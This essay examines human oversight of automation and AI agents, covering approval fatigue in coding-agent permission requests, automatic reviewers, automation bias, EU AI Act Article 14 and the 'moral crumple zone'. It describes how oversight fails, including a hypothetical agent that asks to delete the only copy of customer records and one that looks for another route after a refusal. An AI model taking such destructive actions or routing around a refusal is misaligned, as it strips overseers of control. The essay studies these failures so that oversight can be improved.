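In January 2026 Utah announced a trial in which AI from the company Doctronic would renew some prescriptions for long-term conditions without a doctor approving each one. The trial excluded certain drugs, including those for attention deficit disorder, and doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class. Supporters said quicker renewals would help patients keep taking their medicine. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, warned that leaving doctors out could endanger patients and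 doctors.

Doctronic told the state that its system's treatment plans had matched doctors' plans in 99.2 per cent of 500 urgent-care cases. The percentage does not show how serious the differences were in the other four cases, or who was right. Renewing a prescription is also a different task from treating an urgent complaint. The trial could provide better evidence if researchers compared patients' outcomes with and without a doctor's approval.

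Liability matters more for doctors than it did for the astronauts. A doctor who signs a prescription can lose a lawsuit or a licence over it, so doctors have reason to resist both being left out and having to approve decisions they had no time to check. Doctronic took out malpractice insurance for its system, which helps settle who would pay for a mistake. But an insurer cannot replace a licensing board, which can stop a bad doctor from practising.

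### Must a driverless truck have a driver?

Truck drivers need a special licence, but they cannot claim that their skill is rare, because the United States has about two million heavy-truck drivers. Their unions have mainly turned to lawmakers. In 2023 California's legislature passed a bill, backed by the Teamsters union, to require a trained person in self-driving vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that state regulators already had enough power to keep such vehicles safe, and vetoed a similar bill in 2024. In 2025 Boston's city council considered requiring a human operator in driverless taxis, and the taxi company Waymo opposed the requirement.

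The unions argue that a person can handle situations the software cannot, and that automation threatens hundreds of thousands of jobs. Companies reply that computers do not get drunk or tired, and that requiring a driver would remove most of the savings. Waymo has published figures showing that its vehicles have fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Those figures are useful evidence about taxis in the cities where Waymo operates, but they provide little evidence about whether a loaded truck can stop safely on a motorway.

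Companies as well as workers can demand a person in the seat. In spring 2025 the company Aurora began running trucks between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the cab. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat because Paccar, which made the truck, had asked for one. Aurora said that its software would still do all the driving and that safety did not require the observer. If so, the observer's control was almost entirely symbolic.

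### How far the astronaut pattern holds

All these groups mix safety arguments with a defence of their own work, as Slayton did in 1959. People also tend to trust the arrangement they know. Pilots in 1981 preferred the crew size they had flown with, much as engineers' views on Mercury depended on which machines they had built. People in several of these professions also care about names.

The astronauts' success is harder to repeat. At first there were only seven, they were famous, they alone could hold the job, and they worked beside the engineers who were designing the capsule. Air Force officers come closest, because members of their profession helped decide the rules. Doctors' licences give them an exclusive claim to their work, but a state can make an exception. Airline pilots have public trust and a strong union, but they lost the third seat when an independent panel examined the evidence.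 Drivers are numerous and have allies in legislatures, but a governor's veto stopped them in California.

Astronauts, airline pilots and drivers can argue that their lives depend on the machine, while doctors and drone crews have to rely more on their expertise and responsibility. The professions differ even more in their economics. Mercury existed to put a person in space, so leaving the astronaut out to save money would have defeated the purpose of the flight. Airlines and trucking companies exist to move passengers and freight, so for them the person at the controls is a cost.

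## When can a person overseeing an AI system take control in practice?

A law or a contract can put a person in the driver's seat, as Paccar's request did in Aurora's trucks, but that person may still be unable to take over. Doctors who read a program's suggested diagnosis can also be unable to intervene, as can software developers who supervise AI agents, which run commands, change files or send messages on their own. To override such a system in practice, a person needs a signal that something is wrong, enough understanding to judge it, enough time, practised skill, a control that acts on the system, and the authority to use it without penalty.

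The override fails if any of these six is missing. If each were independently present 90 per cent of the time, all six would be present only about 53 per cent of the time (0.9⁶).

### One approval, step by step

Suppose a developer asks an agent to free up space on a company computer. The agent asks for permission before running certain commands. After the developer has approved 40 harmless commands, the agent asks to run a clean-up script that would delete the only copy of some customer records.

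The developer first has to notice that this request is different. A permission request gives little warning because it looks much the same whether the command is harmless or disastrous. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the AI companies Perplexity and Anthropic identified "approval fatigue" as a central weakness. People get used to the requests and start approving them without reading them.

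If the developer does stop to read, the request may show only the script's name and not which files it will delete. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports and found uninformative requests of this kind in 31 of them. Better information seems to help. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that those who inspected the exact changes to their code were less likely to approve several kinds of risky action, including destructive commands. But people who inspect changes may simply be more careful in general.

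An agent that asks for approval waits for an answer, but it may send more requests than a developer has time to read. OpenAI's engineers gave an example from their own company in which an agent's 10,000 actions would have produced 720 requests for approval (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). Reading them would take six hours at half a minute each. The developer could instead let the agent run and interrupt it when something looks wrong, but the agent may delete a folder in less than a second, before the developer can react.

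Judging the script also takes skill, and developers, like pilots, can lose theirs if a machine does most of the work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because long use of automation weakens the attention and expertise that oversight needs. They recommend that employers rotate people through the job and preserve their skills, and that designers add pauses at important moments. Their position paper draws partly on studies of other activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot. The worry is reasonable, but those studies do not measure how quickly developers lose the ability to judge an agent's commands.

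The "refuse" button stops the script from running, but the agent may then look for another way to free the same space. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) therefore recommends that tools let people rule out a whole approach as well as a single action. Some products also let a person change the details of a proposed action before it runs. A person may also be unable to use a control that exists, as Gagarin might have been with his locked controls. If someone presses "stop" after the deletion, what was deleted can be recovered only if the company has kept a second copy. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers mentioned limits on what the agent could do, a clear view of its actions, or a way to undo them. If an action can be undone, the other conditions are easier to meet, because the developer can still correct a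 mistake noticed the next day.

Finally, the developer needs to be free to refuse. An employer can discourage refusals without forbidding them. If the developer delays the work for an hour to check a script that turns out to be harmless, a manager may ask about the delay, but nobody will ask about a quick approval that did no damage. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that people may keep approving requests out of fatigue, habit or pressure to deliver, rather than because they have come to trust the agent.

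### How often people approve, interrupt and delegate

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97 per cent of its permission requests but reject 39 per cent of its proposed work plans.

An approval rate of 97 per cent cannot show whether reviewers were careless. Suppose one request in 500 is dangerous. A reviewer who refused only the dangerous requests would approve 99.8 per cent of the total, and someone who never read any of them would approve 100 per cent. Anthropic's users approved 97 per cent, so on this assumption most of the requests they refused were not dangerous. Users may have disliked the agent's approach or wanted to do the step themselves. The high rejection rate for plans is equally hard to interpret, since people may reject a safe plan because they want a different feature.

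To measure attention, researchers need to know which requests were dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. In the formula used for Mercury's pilots, that makes c, the chance of a rescue, about 0.14.

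About 17 per cent of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5 per cent of those who had already answered 50 or more requests. This fits approval fatigue. But each tester saw only one such command, so the figures compare different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers from the start.

The testers' own files were not at risk, which probably made them less careful, but they knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic published the study to justify replacing most human approvals with an automatic check, so a low figure supported its argument. Even if people at work rejected three times as many of these commands as the testers did, they would still approve more than half.

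Other figures show people changing how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users of its coding agent let it run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among people who had used it for 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns instead of 5. (A turn is one stretch of work between a person's messages.)

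Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in. That may be right, but people also have more chances to interrupt an agent that never pauses. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32 per cent of cases, was to give the agent missing technical information or a correction. In another 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Most interruptions were not emergency overrides. Anthropic used its own AI model to sort the reasons because privacy rules kept its researchers from reading the sessions. Half of all turns were over in about 45 seconds, leaving little time to spot a serious mistake.

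Both Anthropic and OpenAI now offer an automatic reviewer that decides on most approval requests. Trębacz and colleagues report that with the reviewer, OpenAI's agent stops for human approval about 200 times less often. In their example, 10,000 actions led to 720 requests, and the reviewer passed only three to a person. Anthropic made a similar system the default for most of its individual and small-team customers in August 2026. A person's most important decision is therefore often how much to let the agent do, which they decide at the start.

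Surveys can reveal habits that usage records miss. Wu and colleagues found that 64 per cent of the developers they surveyed often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure was 61 per cent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote and 67 per cent among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Reading the finished code carefully would not have saved the customer records, because the code would not show that a folder had been deleted.

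Knowing about the danger did not make people more careful either. Seventy per cent of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for how long and how often people had used agents. The exact percentages may not hold for developers in general, because the participants were volunteers describing their own behaviour and the researchers kept only 203 of 583 responses after screening out duplicates, bots and suspiciously quick answers.

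### Do people know when to overrule AI advice?

Approving a command is one kind of oversight. In many jobs, the AI system instead gives advice and a person makes the decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. In more than 95 per cent of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision.

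The differences are given as Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two average scores by how widely individual scores spread. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). When people alone were better than the AI, the two together did better than either (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI alone was better, the two together did worse than the AI (*g* = −0.54).

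One set of experiments shows the pattern clearly, because the researchers used the same procedure and an equally accurate AI for different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognizing when the machine is wrong, while people who are poor at it overrule the machine at the wrong times. If so, a person is most useful as an overseer while still better than the machine, and loses that advantage as the machine improves.

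Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, the kind that writes text and code, and used AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. Their results from 420 papers were similar: people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most researchers had not tested the AI alone. The team checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some extraction errors could remain.

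The 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task, though the studies with divided work may have differed from the rest in other ways. Fitts and colleagues recommended a similar division in 1951.

Neither analysis shows whether a human override is worth having. An average can give a hundred small errors the same weight as one large one, so it can miss the value of an overseer who makes many small decisions slightly worse but prevents a rare disaster. The comparison with "the better of the two" also assumes an organisation knows in advance which one is better.

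An experiment in medicine tested more directly whether experts notice bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

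Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly with correct suggestions, but only 20 per cent with wrong ones. The accuracy of the most experienced radiologists also fell, from 82 to 46 per cent. Researchers call this tendency to go along with a machine automation bias. An AI system that was wrong on 12 of 40 mammograms would be unusually bad, and radiologists might learn to distrust it. But a system that was rarely wrong would give them less practice in disagreeing with it.

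Doctors can also make too little use of good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 randomised trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors with access gained almost nothing from a model that was better than they were, at least on written cases.

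A trial with real consultations found no sign that doctors were copying the machine. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, some doctors received help from a chatbot called PreA and others did not. A computer did little better than chance at telling the two groups' clinical notes apart, and the doctors' diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is reassuring about everyday use, but unlike Dratsch and colleagues, the researchers did not plant errors in the chatbot's assessments. If the chatbot mostly agreed with what doctors would have decided anyway, the two groups' notes would look alike whether or not doctors were checking its work.

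### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in areas such as hiring, education and policing. An ordinary coding agent would probably not count as high-risk. The current text of the rule, on the European Commission's page *Article 14*, requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The company that develops the system (the provider) builds in some oversight measures and identifies others for the organisation that uses it (the deployer) to carry out.

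The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to halt the system safely with a "stop" button or something similar. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so a system with greater risks needs stronger oversight.

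Article 14 covers the signal, the understanding and the control fairly well. It does not cover how much time the overseer should have, how to keep skills in practice, or protection for someone who stops the system and turns out to be wrong. The phrase "competence, training and authority" appears only in a special rule for identifying people by their faces or other physical features. Under that rule, two people with those qualities must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border control. Article 26 of the Act requires deployers to choose overseers with all three qualities.

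The provision on automation bias looks weak because a person can know about the bias and still trust machines too much. In the survey of developers, those who knew about problems with agents were no more careful than the others. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point to another difficulty, that the Act divides responsibility for reducing the bias unevenly between providers and deployers. The provider designs the screen, and the deployer decides how many cases a person must get through in an hour.

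The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that year and postponed them. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that already have their own safety rules.

### Ben Green's objection

There are good reasons for such rules. A person may catch an error that the system's designers did not foresee. Someone refused a benefit may also reasonably want a human to consider their circumstances, and want to know whom to name in an appeal. These reasons of dignity and accountability hold even if the person is no more accurate than the machine.

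Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, accepts that these concerns are real but argues that oversight rules do little about them. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world, which assumed that people could oversee an algorithm's decisions. Most of the research he reviewed suggested that people could not do this reliably. He also argues that when oversight does not work, rules meant to restrain bad algorithms can make them easier to introduce, because officials can justify a flawed or controversial system by saying that a person is checking it.

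He proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify in writing why it should use one at all, with evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval.

The later experiments partly support Green's first criticism. People who approve long series of commands, or who know less about a task than the machine does, make poor overseers. But the results with bird pictures show that people can improve on a machine when they know the subject well, so oversight does not always fail. Green's demand for evidence is sensible in both cases, since it would let an agency keep oversight where it works.

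His criticism also applies to dignity. A caseworker who has two minutes per file and has to explain every departure from the algorithm's score cannot give anyone individual consideration, so the algorithm effectively makes the decision even though a person signs it.

### The moral crumple zone

If the developer in the example approves the script and the customer records disappear, the log will record a human approval. It will probably not record that the request named only the script, that it was the 41st that day, or that a manager was waiting, so it would be easy to blame the developer.

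The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator takes the blame for an accident and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it, despite having had little control over what happened. Soviet officials did this to the crew of Soyuz 15 when they blamed them for a fault in the automatic docking system. Green similarly argues that government agencies and the companies that sell to them can push responsibility for an algorithm's harm onto junior staff.

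Not everyone who takes the blame is in a moral crumple zone. It would be fair to hold the developer responsible for approving the request if it had listed the folder, the developer had had plenty of time, and the company had encouraged people to refuse when in doubt. An investigator could use the six conditions to tell these cases apart, asking how many requests the developer had answered that day, what the screen showed, and what had happened to colleagues who refused. Answering these questions requires records, and only 20 per cent of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues said they logged or audited what their agents did.

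### Who gains from keeping or removing the person

Doctors worry about being liable for an AI system's decisions, but liability gives organisations a reason to keep a person in the loop even when that person can do little. If a customer approves the system's decision, the company that supplied the system can argue that the customer made it.

Keeping a human overseer also reassures the public and the managers who buy the system. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a speaker who complained that people treat human oversight as a "panacea" and think they no longer have to worry about a system once someone is looking over it. When people think this way, the overseer's control is largely symbolic, and it may do harm if it leads them to skip other checks.

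Cost is mostly a reason to ask people for permission less often. Anthropic says that among its business customers, people who used the automatic reviewer submitted about 25 per cent more code changes. They may already have been busier developers, and more changes do not necessarily mean better software. OpenAI's engineers wrote that a team of agents "cannot halt production every few minutes" to wait for permission. Both companies also argue that fewer requests make people safer, because tired users otherwise turn the checks off. This is plausible, but it also helps the companies sell products that let customers get more work done.

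Competition between countries and companies adds to the pressure. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes that supporters of the EU's amendment spoke of "simplification" and "protecting Europe's competitiveness". Raposo thinks the AI Act regulates too much, but considers the changes mostly cosmetic and says that Brussels only gained time. The delay also had a practical reason, which was that the bodies writing the technical standards companies would use to show compliance had missed their deadlines in April and August 2025. All but one of those standards were still unfinished in October 2026.

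Overseers also have their own professional standing to consider. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83 per cent of developers said agents had reduced their workload, but 63 per cent found at least half of the supervision tasks they were asked about very or extremely demanding. The developers who found it hardest to monitor agents while doing other work were more likely to say that their job had become less satisfying and that other people's productivity made them doubt their own way of working. Such a developer has reason to defend careful review as skilled work, but also to click "approve" to keep up with everyone else.
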